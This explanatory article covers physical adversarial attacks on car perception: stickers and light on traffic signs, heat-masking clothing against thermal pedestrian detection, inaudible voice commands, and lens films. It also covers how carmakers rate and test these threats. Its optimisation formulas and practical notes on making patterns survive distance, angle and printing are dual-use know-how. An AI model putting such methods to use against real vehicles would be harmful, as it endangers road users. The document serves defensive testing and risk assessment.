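# Adversarial attacks on vehicle perception: traffic signs, thermal pedestrian detection and voice commands

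## How cars see and hear, and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial attack on vehicle perception is a deliberate change to an object, a light or a sound that makes a car's software misinterpret its surroundings or its passengers. Researchers have hidden stop signs from detectors with stickers, made infrared detectors miss pedestrians, and played sounds that voice assistants transcribed as commands. The attacks work because cars interpret images and speech with models trained on examples, mostly neural networks, and an attacker can search such a model for inputs it gets wrong. The effect of a wrong output on the car depends on the software around the model.

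### From a stop sign to the brakes

A car detects a stop sign with a camera, usually mounted behind the windscreen. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras at thirteen. The camera sends a stream of still images, called frames, to an object detector. This neural network outputs boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes with confidence below a threshold. Detectors such as YOLO locate and label objects in one pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, which is slower but tends to be more accurate.

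A single frame seldom determines what the car does, because a tracker links boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and usually needs several agreeing frames before it reports that object. The planner uses the tracked objects, the map and the car's speed to compute a path that ends at the stop line, and the controller turns that path into brake pressure. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes much the same chain, from sensing through data processing and perception to planning and control. An error can disappear at any of these stages. For instance, the robotaxi company Zoox gives its vehicles a detailed map that, according to The Robot Report, already holds the location of traffic symbols, so a stop sign that the cameras miss may still reach the planner.

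Cars differ in how much of this chain runs without a person. The standard SAE J3016 grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the car offers driver assistance. It may steer and brake, but a person must supervise it throughout, and in many models sign recognition only lights up an icon on the dashboard. From Level 3 up, it is called automated driving. Caixin Global's *Zeekr Unveils Plan for L3 Autonomous Driving in Upcoming 9X Model* (2025) describes Level 3 as shifting control from the driver to the system under specific conditions. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within a set area or set conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would need none anywhere. In August 2026 Zoox announced that it would start charging fares in Las Vegas for rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel or brake pedal, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*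 (2026). A driver can overrule a wrong dashboard icon, but a passenger in that robotaxi cannot take over the steering.

### What a thermal camera adds at night

A thermal camera images the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects give off, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. It needs no headlights or street lamps, and a person on a cold road stands out brightly. The camera has to sit outside the cabin because windscreen glass blocks this radiation. When the reviewer in New Atlas' *Vantrue brings affordable thermal vision to its dashcam* put one on his dashboard, he got a picture of the windscreen's own heat. In a statement carried by The Auto Channel's *Making Night Driving Safer* (2026), Raytron, a Chinese supplier, claims thermal detection beyond 300 metres, compared with 100 to 150 metres of visibility with headlights, but gives no test conditions.

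Thermal cameras remain uncommon in cars in 2026. Cadillac introduced the first automotive thermal night vision in 2000, according to SPIE's *Autonomous vehicle industry remains cool to thermal imaging*. A General Motors service bulletin, *K172 Night Vision Camera TAC Restriction* (2026), covers the Cadillac Escalade family, the Cadillac Vistiq and the GMC Yukon. On these cars the system only warns the driver and will not activate braking or steering, according to Cadillac's *Night Vision* page. The Zeekr 9X feeds thermal images into automatic emergency braking, which Raytron calls a world first. DiDi's robotaxi carries Raytron cameras, and the Zoox robotaxi has four thermal cameras, one at each corner, according to 4brad's *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*. In China, new passenger cars carried 19,000 infrared night-vision cameras from January to September 2025, nearly five times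 as many as a year earlier, according to *Automotive Infrared Night Vision System Research Report, 2025* (2025).

So the same attack can have different consequences in different cars. If the thermal detector misses a pedestrian, an Escalade driver gets no warning, and a 9X might not brake unless its radar or visible-light camera detects the person.

### From a spoken order to an action

When a passenger says "open the window", microphones in the cabin turn the sound wave into a voltage, which a converter samples many thousands of times a second. A small model continuously monitors the audio for a wake word. When it detects one, the audio goes to the speech recogniser, a model that turns sound into text. A language-understanding component then maps the text to an intent (open), a target (window) and perhaps a detail (passenger side). In newer assistants, a large language model does this mapping.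 A final component checks whether the car permits the command at its current speed, may ask for confirmation, and sends the request to the window motor.

The speech-processing chain resembles the camera's, except that most cabin commands are spoken only once. A detector can correct a mistake about a sign over many frames, but a speech recogniser often has only a single utterance to work from, in which case the later checks are the only protection against a false command.

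### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Two formulations are common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label, with every pixel kept within its valid range. The other formulation fixes the size of the change and asks for the most damage:

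maximise J(x + η, y), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here y is the correct label, J is the error that training reduces, η is the change, and ε is the limit on that change. Training computes how J varies with the model's weights and adjusts them to lower J. The attacker uses the same calculation on the pixels, but adjusts them to raise J. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, whichever increases J.

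A toy classifier shows why small changes suffice. Suppose that it takes 1,000 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, and that a positive total means "stop sign". Half of the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1. In one photograph of a sign, the pixels under positive weights have the value 0.52 and the pixels under negative weights 0.48. The score is

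500 × 0.1 × 0.52 − 500 × 0.1 × 0.48 = 26 − 24 = 2

and the classifier correctly outputs "stop sign". Now allow a change of 0.03 per pixel, about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel under a positive weight and brightens every pixel under a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.003, the thousand together lower it by 3, and the new score is −1. The sign is gone. If a coin toss had set the direction of each change, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.1 (0.03 × 0.1 × √1,000). With more pixels the gap widens, since the worst-case shift grows in proportion to their number and the random shift only with its square root.

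Real models behave in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, and changes of up to 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, because the images are almost pure black and white and the changes are at most a quarter of the brightness range. On a colour photograph, a change of 0.007 was enough to alter the output of GoogLeNet, a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise. Noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none. A model that works well despite rain, blur and sensor noise may therefore have no resistance to an attack, so testers have to measure the two kinds of robustness separately.

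Researchers disagree about how far the toy example explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output changes slope between an image and its adversarial counterpart. The two points lay on different linear pieces, and the slope changed more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The linear account still yields attacks that work, but it describes the networks only roughly at best.

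Research on adversarial inputs began before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Fake fingerprints had fooled biometric scanners even earlier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradients to find such evasions systematically against classifiers including neural networks. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that the best image classifiers of the day were vulnerable to them too. The subject drew wide attention at that point.

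### Why a pattern found on one model can mislead another

The attacker in the toy example knew every weight, but the same pattern can also fool a classifier whose weights the attacker has never seen. Suppose a second classifier was trained on other photographs. Its weights are the same size as the first one's but have the same sign on only 800 of the 1,000 pixels, and it gives the clean traffic sign a score of 1.2. The pattern made for the first classifier pushes this score down on 800 pixels and up on 200, a net fall of 600 × 0.003 = 1.8. The score drops to −0.6, so the second classifier fails too. The attack works on both because they were trained for the same task and learned similar weights.

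Goodfellow and colleagues offered essentially this explanation, with some evidence. They built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on a much simpler classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which is hard to explain if each model's flaws are random and unique to it. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports further evidence. Averaging the changes computed on many different networks cancelled the noise peculiar to each one and left shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that each cause errors on most natural images and carry over between networks.

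Adversarial inputs still do not transfer reliably between models. When Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial digits made for one model and tested them on another, using six small models, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. A published transfer result for one detector is therefore weak evidence about the detector in a particular car.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

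A physical attack changes the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor, rather than the pixels in the car's memory. The most common tool is the patch, a printed or material pattern that covers one area of an object and misleads a model. Because the car approaches from changing distances and angles, the designer has to optimise the patch over many views at once.

A hiding attack stops a system from detecting an object, an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there, and a misclassification attack makes it label a detected object wrongly. Gupta and Passerone collect cases of each: a pattern that conceals pedestrians from an infrared detector, electronic displays that produce phantom pedestrians, and altered stop signs that a detector consistently labelled as something else. Some researchers would also count a misclassification as hiding if, for example, a car takes a stop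 sign for a billboard and so responds as if the sign were not there. A tester comparing two papers therefore needs to know how each one counted such cases.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst-case test. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, and then uses it on a target whose workings are unknown. An attacker can also query the target repeatedly and refine the attack based on its outputs. Wang and colleagues consider transfer the realistic case for production cars because manufacturers do not publish their models. A successful white-box attack proves that the model has a weakness, but not that an outsider could find it. A failed transfer attack proves very little, because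 an attack built on a better surrogate might have succeeded.

Finally, some attacks exploit the physics of the sensor rather than the model. In the GhostStripe attack, which Gupta and Passerone describe, light-emitting diodes flicker too fast for people to notice, but the camera reads its image row by row and records stripes across an ordinary sign. Similarly, some microphones convert ultrasound, which people cannot hear, into signals in the audible band. Retraining the model may help against a patch, which the camera records accurately, but a corrupted signal may have to be fixed in the hardware, with a different shutter or a filter.

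### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of attempts in which it achieves its aim, so it depends on what counts as an attempt, which can be a frame, a drive past a sign or a spoken command. For example, suppose a car passes a stop sign with a patch on it and records ten frames, all showing the sign. The detector misses the sign in the first seven frames and finds it in the last three. Counted by frame, the hiding attack has a success rate of 70%. If the aim was to keep the detector from ever finding the sign during the drive, the attack failed in its only attempt, and the rate is 0%. If the detector would have missed the sign in two of the frames even without the patch, because the sign was still small and far off, the patch caused at most five of the misses. These rates measure model-level success, which concerns the detector's output. System-level success, which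 is a change in what the vehicle displays or does, must be measured separately.

Researchers also report average precision, a detector's score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently, often by at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. To compute the score, one ranks all the detections by confidence and works down the list. In the ten attacked frames, let the detector output its three correct boxes and one false one:

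| Rank | Confidence | On a real sign? | Precision so far | Signs found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3 of 10 |

Average precision is the sum of the precision at each correct detection, divided by the number of real signs, though benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways. With the patch, it is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) / 10 = 0.275. In the clean recording, the detector found eight signs and ranked all eight above its one false box. That gives 8/10 = 0.80, so the patch cut the score by about two thirds.

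False detections can cause a similar fall in average precision. If the detector finds all ten signs but also outputs ten false boxes with higher confidence, its average precision is about 0.33. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the detector missed real signs or reported false ones.

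## Deciding which attacks are worth testing

A carmaker cannot test its perception software against every sticker, lamp and sound that researchers have tried, so it has to rank the threats first. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out a method. An assessor describes each threat as a short scenario, rates how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do, and combines the ratings into a risk value.

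The ranking can only cover threats that someone has listed. At the vehicle security conference VehicleSec in August 2026, Woo and Lee reported that adding AI-specific threat catalogues to a general-purpose one exposed 29% more AI-specific risks in an automated driving system (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026).

### How the standard rates an attack

Feasibility has four levels. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains, an attack that takes little effort rates "high", and one that takes very great effort rates "very low". The standard accepts several ways of judging the effort. The most detailed one scores five factors and, as No Magic, a maker of engineering software, describes in its documentation, adds up the points. The standard's annex suggests these values:

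| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

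A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The assessor then rates the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. For safety, "severe" means that people could die. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 2 at very low. For the same feasibility ratings, a major impact gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, a moderate one gives 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a negligible one always gives 1. Carmakers may use a different matrix. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that a carmaker writes a "cybersecurity goal" for the design if it decides to reduce a risk, and records a "cybersecurity claim" if it decides to share or retain the risk. The tester uses the goals to decide what to test.

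### Five attacks on one robotaxi

The example vehicle is a Level 4 robotaxi that detects stop signs with cameras alone, relies mainly on thermal cameras to detect pedestrians at night, and lets passengers open the windows by voice. Every score and impact level in this table is the author's judgement, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with any of them.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
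|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern hides a stop sign | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | low | severe | 3 |
| Light makes a speed limit read higher | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 17 | medium | major | 3 |
| Clothing masks a pedestrian's heat | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | high | severe | 5 |
| Inaudible command from outside opens a window | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | low | moderate | 2 |
| Film over a sensor shifts its view | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | high | severe | 5 |

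The altered sign gets most of its points for time, and some evidence supports that score. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce a published white-box attack that designs printed patches for traffic signs. Their version fooled the classifier on 75.37% of digitally varied images, close to the original's 77.53%. When they varied the images in other ways, the success rate fell to 54.97%. In another digital test, a change of perspective alone cut the success rate from 70% to 23%. They also stuck patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory, where a small change in camera angle could make the attack succeed or fail. They concluded that attacking signs on real roads takes a significant investment of resources and knowledge.

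That was one attack, tried by two people with limited time. If a month is enough, the total drops from 24 to 11, feasibility rises to high and the risk value becomes 5. The same happens if somebody publishes a pattern that works on a production car, because anyone who prints it won't need the months or the expertise. In his VehicleSec keynote, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity warned that AI may make attacks on vehicles in general technically easier and cheaper. An assessor should redo this row whenever the published attacks improve.

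Shining light on a sign takes less preparation. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h one. But the sun, the mirror and the passing car have to line up, so the attack gets 10 points for window of opportunity. Its impact is rated major rather than severe because the robotaxi still brakes for the cars and people it detects.

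Heat-masking clothing gets the highest risk value, 5, but the person most likely to die is the wearer. None of the five factors measures motive, so the value overstates the danger from attackers. Winter coats also keep heat in, and the value is not too high for that danger, so this case belongs in the ordinary safety tests whether or not anyone would mask their heat on purpose.

The inaudible command has a low risk value because a source outside the car has to get ultrasound through closed windows. A command hidden in a song that the passengers play would score 1 for window of opportunity instead of 10, which would lower the total to 12 and raise the risk value to 3. If the car also let passengers unlock the doors or change the route by voice, the impact rating would also have to rise.

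The newest of these attacks, Perspective-Shift, covers a camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented it at VehicleSec 2026, where they won the best paper award. They tested it in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A shift of 20° was enough to disrupt lane detection and the lidar-based estimate of the car's own movement, which could send the car into the opposite lane. With such a shift, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lane widths.

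The detectors' confidence hardly changed because the objects were still clearly visible but appeared in the wrong place. A test that only counts missed objects would therefore pass a car that is about to steer into oncoming traffic, so the tester also has to measure position errors. The attacker must touch the car, but Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that both sensors can be reached from outside and few owners check them for tape.

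A second sensor that backs up the first justifies a lower impact rating only after a test in which the attack targets both. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, warns that attackers can exploit the redundancy that is supposed to make a car safe. Its proof-of-concept simulation combined infrared and lidar spoofing to attack the fusion of the two sensors.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

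Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that anyone who wanted to make self-driving cars crash would bother with an adversarial stop sign. Putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over takes far less effort and expertise. Knocking the sign over and adding an adversarial pattern both make the car miss it, but on the scale above the first scores about 1 point (again the author's judgement) and the second scores 24.

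They also argued that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and no detector finds every sign. A car that is safe in these cases should also be safe when a sticker hides the sign. If training against tiny adversarial changes makes a classifier worse on ordinary signs, it may not be worth doing.

Defenders of the research have three main replies. One is that an altered sign may look normal to people. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti and made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Somebody will soon report a fallen sign, but graffiti can stay up for months. Subtlety doesn't help an attacker who wants to cause a single crash right away, though Gilmer and colleagues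 grant that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. They call these particular stickers "far from subtle".

The reply works better for the film on a sensor, a lamp that leaves no trace once it is off, and clothing that looks like an ordinary coat. It works best for inaudible commands, since a passenger would notice a stranger shouting at the car. Even then, as Gilmer and colleagues note of home assistants, it holds only if a person is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.

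One pattern may work on every car with the same perception model, but this is no advantage over knocking down a sign, which affects every car and human drivers as well. The advantage of a pattern is that anyone can print it once an expert has designed it. This holds for signs and for patterned clothing, as long as the pattern transfers to the cars in question. Scale adds the most to sound attacks, because one broadcast could reach thousands of cars at once. A mirror or lamp affects the cars that pass while it is in place, much as a bag over the sign would.

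The reply fails for the film on a sensor. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that manipulate the scene from attacks that manipulate the camera, and the film is the second kind. It affects only the car that carries it, whereas an altered sign can affect any car that passes. Hamon and Junklewitz say that an attack on a whole fleet would raise the impact by orders of magnitude, but they describe a digital attack through the cars' software or the firmware servers rather than a physical one such as a sticker.

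The last reply is that an attacker can create signs as well as remove them. EV Design & Manufacturing's *low tech chaos* reports that Israeli researchers projected false speed limits onto trees, which made some cars accelerate, and images of people onto streets, which made some cars brake suddenly. Knocking over a sign cannot do that, but putting up a stolen one can, and Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. So the reply holds for printed patterns and for light only if people overlook the result, because it lasts a moment or doesn't look like a sign to them. It also holds for inaudible commands, which create an order that no passenger gave. It does not hold for heat-masking clothing, which can only hide the wearer, or for the film, which moves objects that are already there.

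The objection mostly stands for a hidden stop sign. The tester can easily act on it by removing the sign from the test track and watching what the car does at the junction. If the car crosses safely, a hiding attack on that sign adds little danger. If it doesn't, a storm that knocks the sign down could cause the same crash as an attack. False signs and raised speed limits need their own tests, because a car that copes with a missing sign may still respond to a false one.

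### What has happened on public roads

Nearly all the known cases are research demonstrations, many of them run away from traffic. In the Israeli experiments, false lane markings made a Tesla on autopilot veer into the oncoming lane, but the test took place in an empty car park. Such tests show that an attack can work, but an assessor can learn very little from them about how often anyone will try it.

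Pranksters and protesters have mostly used cruder methods than adversarial patterns, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted. In July 2023, for example, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stalled Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

Weimerskirch said in his VehicleSec keynote that confirmed security incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning (changing the engine software). In the other keynote, Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, discussed fifteen years of research that includes remote takeovers of brakes and steering. He found "little evidence" of similar attacks outside research. Both were speaking about car hacking in general rather than attacks on perception, but the question Savage set out to explore, what makes an attack attractive, applies here too. An attacker can't make money from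 a misread stop sign the way a thief can from a stolen car.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case in which investigators traced a crash or crime to an adversarial example on a public road. The record may be incomplete, since a car may not log a sign it misses and an investigator may mistake adversarial stickers for graffiti. Still, assessors have no evidence for claiming that such attacks are common.

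### Targets beyond signs, pedestrians and speech

Two demonstrations from 2026 suggest that a list of threats needs regular updates. The first concerns distance. Some vehicles measure it with stereo cameras, which photograph the scene from two positions and match each point in one image to the same point in the other. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is how far the point shifts between the images. Suppose that f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. A car 15 metres ahead then shifts by 20 pixels. If its rear carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour, measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the car at 10 metres.

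A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger automatic braking in the car behind. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. It used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, so the result does not show how often the error would occur in ordinary traffic. But regular patterns such as striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker, so Rampazzi calls it a safety problem. As with the winter coat, a low feasibility rating for the attack would not be a reason to skip the test.

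The other demonstration targeted a roadside camera that watches cars. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacker conference in August 2026. According to his account in Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one. This was a single test, after some 31 million trials during development. A VehicleSec paper reports a related attack, in which patterns on less than 6.2% of a digital number plate misled three plate-reading systems.

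Drivers may want to use such wraps to avoid surveillance or tolls, a motive that people attacking signs don't have. If the wraps became popular, they would be in front of other cars' cameras every day. Carscoops reports no test of whether the pattern also hides the Toyota from the detector of the car behind. A carmaker could run that test on a closed track, and it would matter even if the owner of the wrapped car meant no harm.

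## Testing sign recognition against stickers, posters and light

Most patterns computed for a single photograph of a sign stop working on the road, where the car's camera captures the sign many times a second from changing positions. Attack designers therefore compute each pattern over many views at once. A tester needs to know which views they used, because the pattern's success rate holds only for those views.

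### Why a pattern for one photograph fails on the road

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the stereo example above, records a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign as 150 pixels across at 5 metres (1,000 × 0.75 / 5) and 25 pixels across at 30 metres. A speck one centimetre wide spans 2 pixels at 5 metres but only a third of a pixel at 30, where the camera blends it with the paint around it. A pattern that depends on such specks has no effect for most of the approach.

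Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured the effect of distance. They cropped stop signs out of 100 photographs and computed adversarial versions of each against the detector YOLO, using three standard methods. None of the methods took changes of view into account. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from two distances and counted how many YOLO detected:

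| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the many-step attack hid more than half of the signs that YOLO would otherwise have found, but at 1.5 metres it made almost no difference.

An adversarial pattern can have a larger relative effect from further away. Lu's group also printed signs that they had altered to fool a sign classifier, and ran YOLO on photographs of the prints. At half a metre, YOLO detected 67% of the unaltered prints and 47% of those altered with the fast gradient sign method. At 1.5 metres it detected 30% and 7%, so the attack reduced detection by a larger proportion at the greater distance. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns that attacks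 on the classifier produced. Testing at only one distance can therefore miss an attack that works at another.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues list viewing angle, lighting, and dirt on the lens or the sign as obstacles to a physical attack, along with distance. An attacker also can't alter the background, as digital attacks do. The camera's sensor may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce some colours badly.

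### Averaging the loss over many views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard solution, expectation over transformation. At each step of the search, the attacker's software makes several altered copies of the image with the current pattern on it, such as smaller, rotated or darker ones. It computes the loss on every copy, averages the results and adjusts the pattern to improve that average, which mathematicians call the "expectation".

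A small example shows what averaging gains and what it leaves open. Three patterns are meant to hide a stop sign from a detector that reports a sign at a confidence of 0.5 or more:

| Pattern | Confidence at 5 m | At 15 m | At 30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

An attacker who judges the patterns only by the 5-metre picture has no reason to prefer C to A, and would reject B, the only pattern that hides the sign at all three distances. Averaging across the distances rules out A but favours C over B, even though the detector still finds the sign with C on it at 30 metres. A tester should report each distance separately, because a pattern with a good average can still fail at some distances.

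Eykholt and colleagues built the average into a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for the pattern δ that does the following:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

- **M·δ** is the pattern after masking. The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros, and multiplying by it deletes every change outside the chosen area. This keeps the pattern on the sign and lets the designer give it the outline of graffiti.
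- **λ‖M·δ‖ₚ** is a penalty for large changes. The bars stand for the overall size of the change, p selects the way of measuring it, and λ sets how much it counts. A higher λ gives a fainter pattern.
- **NPS**, the non-printability score, is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, one multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. With a printer that has only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and black adds 0 × 1 = 0.
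- **E[ … ]** is the average over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ turns and stretches the pattern to match the sign in each picture, f is the classifier, y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and J is the error measured against that label.

RP2 lowers J because it measures J against a chosen wrong label, while the attacks in the first section raised J because they measured it against the correct one. The pictures are a mix of real photographs, taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and artificially altered copies. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected simulation to miss some physical effects.

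The manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a ready-made component that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. Testers still have to choose the transformations, and a narrow choice will produce a weak attack that makes the model look safer than it is.

### RP2 in the laboratory and from a moving car

RP2 is a white-box misclassification attack. Its designers tested it on two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%. Both classifiers take images already cropped to the sign.

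In the laboratory, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). LISA-CNN labelled a stop sign covered with an adversarial poster "speed limit 45" from all 15. Black and white stickers in the style of abstract art also succeeded from all 15, and stickers resembling graffiti from 10. Similar art stickers made GTSRB-CNN output "speed limit 80" from 12 positions. With only 15 photographs per sign, each one changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. The team photographed the signs at angles of up to 60° from 5 feet away, but only head-on from 25 feet or more.

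For the road test, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, driving towards it along a straight track from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They recorded two runs and classified every tenth frame. The poster fooled LISA-CNN in all of the classified frames. The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%. The researchers did not test the car's own sign recognition.

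The team counted an attack as successful only if the classifier correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. This control is worth copying because it separates the effect of the stickers from the ordinary difficulty of the view. Less realistically, the team cropped every frame by hand. When they later cropped images partly at random, the art stickers produced the intended label in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers gave a wrong label, intended or not, in 90% and 100% of images respectively.

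### Do attacks on cropped signs carry over to detectors?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected mainly that nobody crops the frames by hand in a real car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

They gave several explanations. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so RP2's task was easier than it seemed. The classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker needs to change few pixels, while each prediction in YOLO uses at least 64 by 64. A detector's boxes also rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern's position within the box changes from frame to frame, and the detector can use the scenery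 around the sign as well. They argued that an attack on a classifier of neatly cropped signs is no particular threat, since no application needs such a classifier.

The explanations are sound, but the experiment could not show that detectors resist physical attacks. RP2 had computed the signs to fool two small classifiers, so showing them to YOLO tested only whether the attack transferred. Lu and colleagues said that detectors were not necessarily immune, and claimed only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object.

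Two months later, they came close to doing it themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took N frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and minimised

Φ = (1/N) × the sum, over all frames, of the highest stop-sign confidence in any box

Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because they evaluate many overlapping boxes instead of giving one answer per crop, and one confident box is enough to find the sign. Lu and colleagues produced three patterns from 12 videos. All three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when digitally inserted into other videos. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past. Two of the printed signs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, stayed undetected throughout the video, though they suspected that poor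 contrast with a tree behind it had helped.

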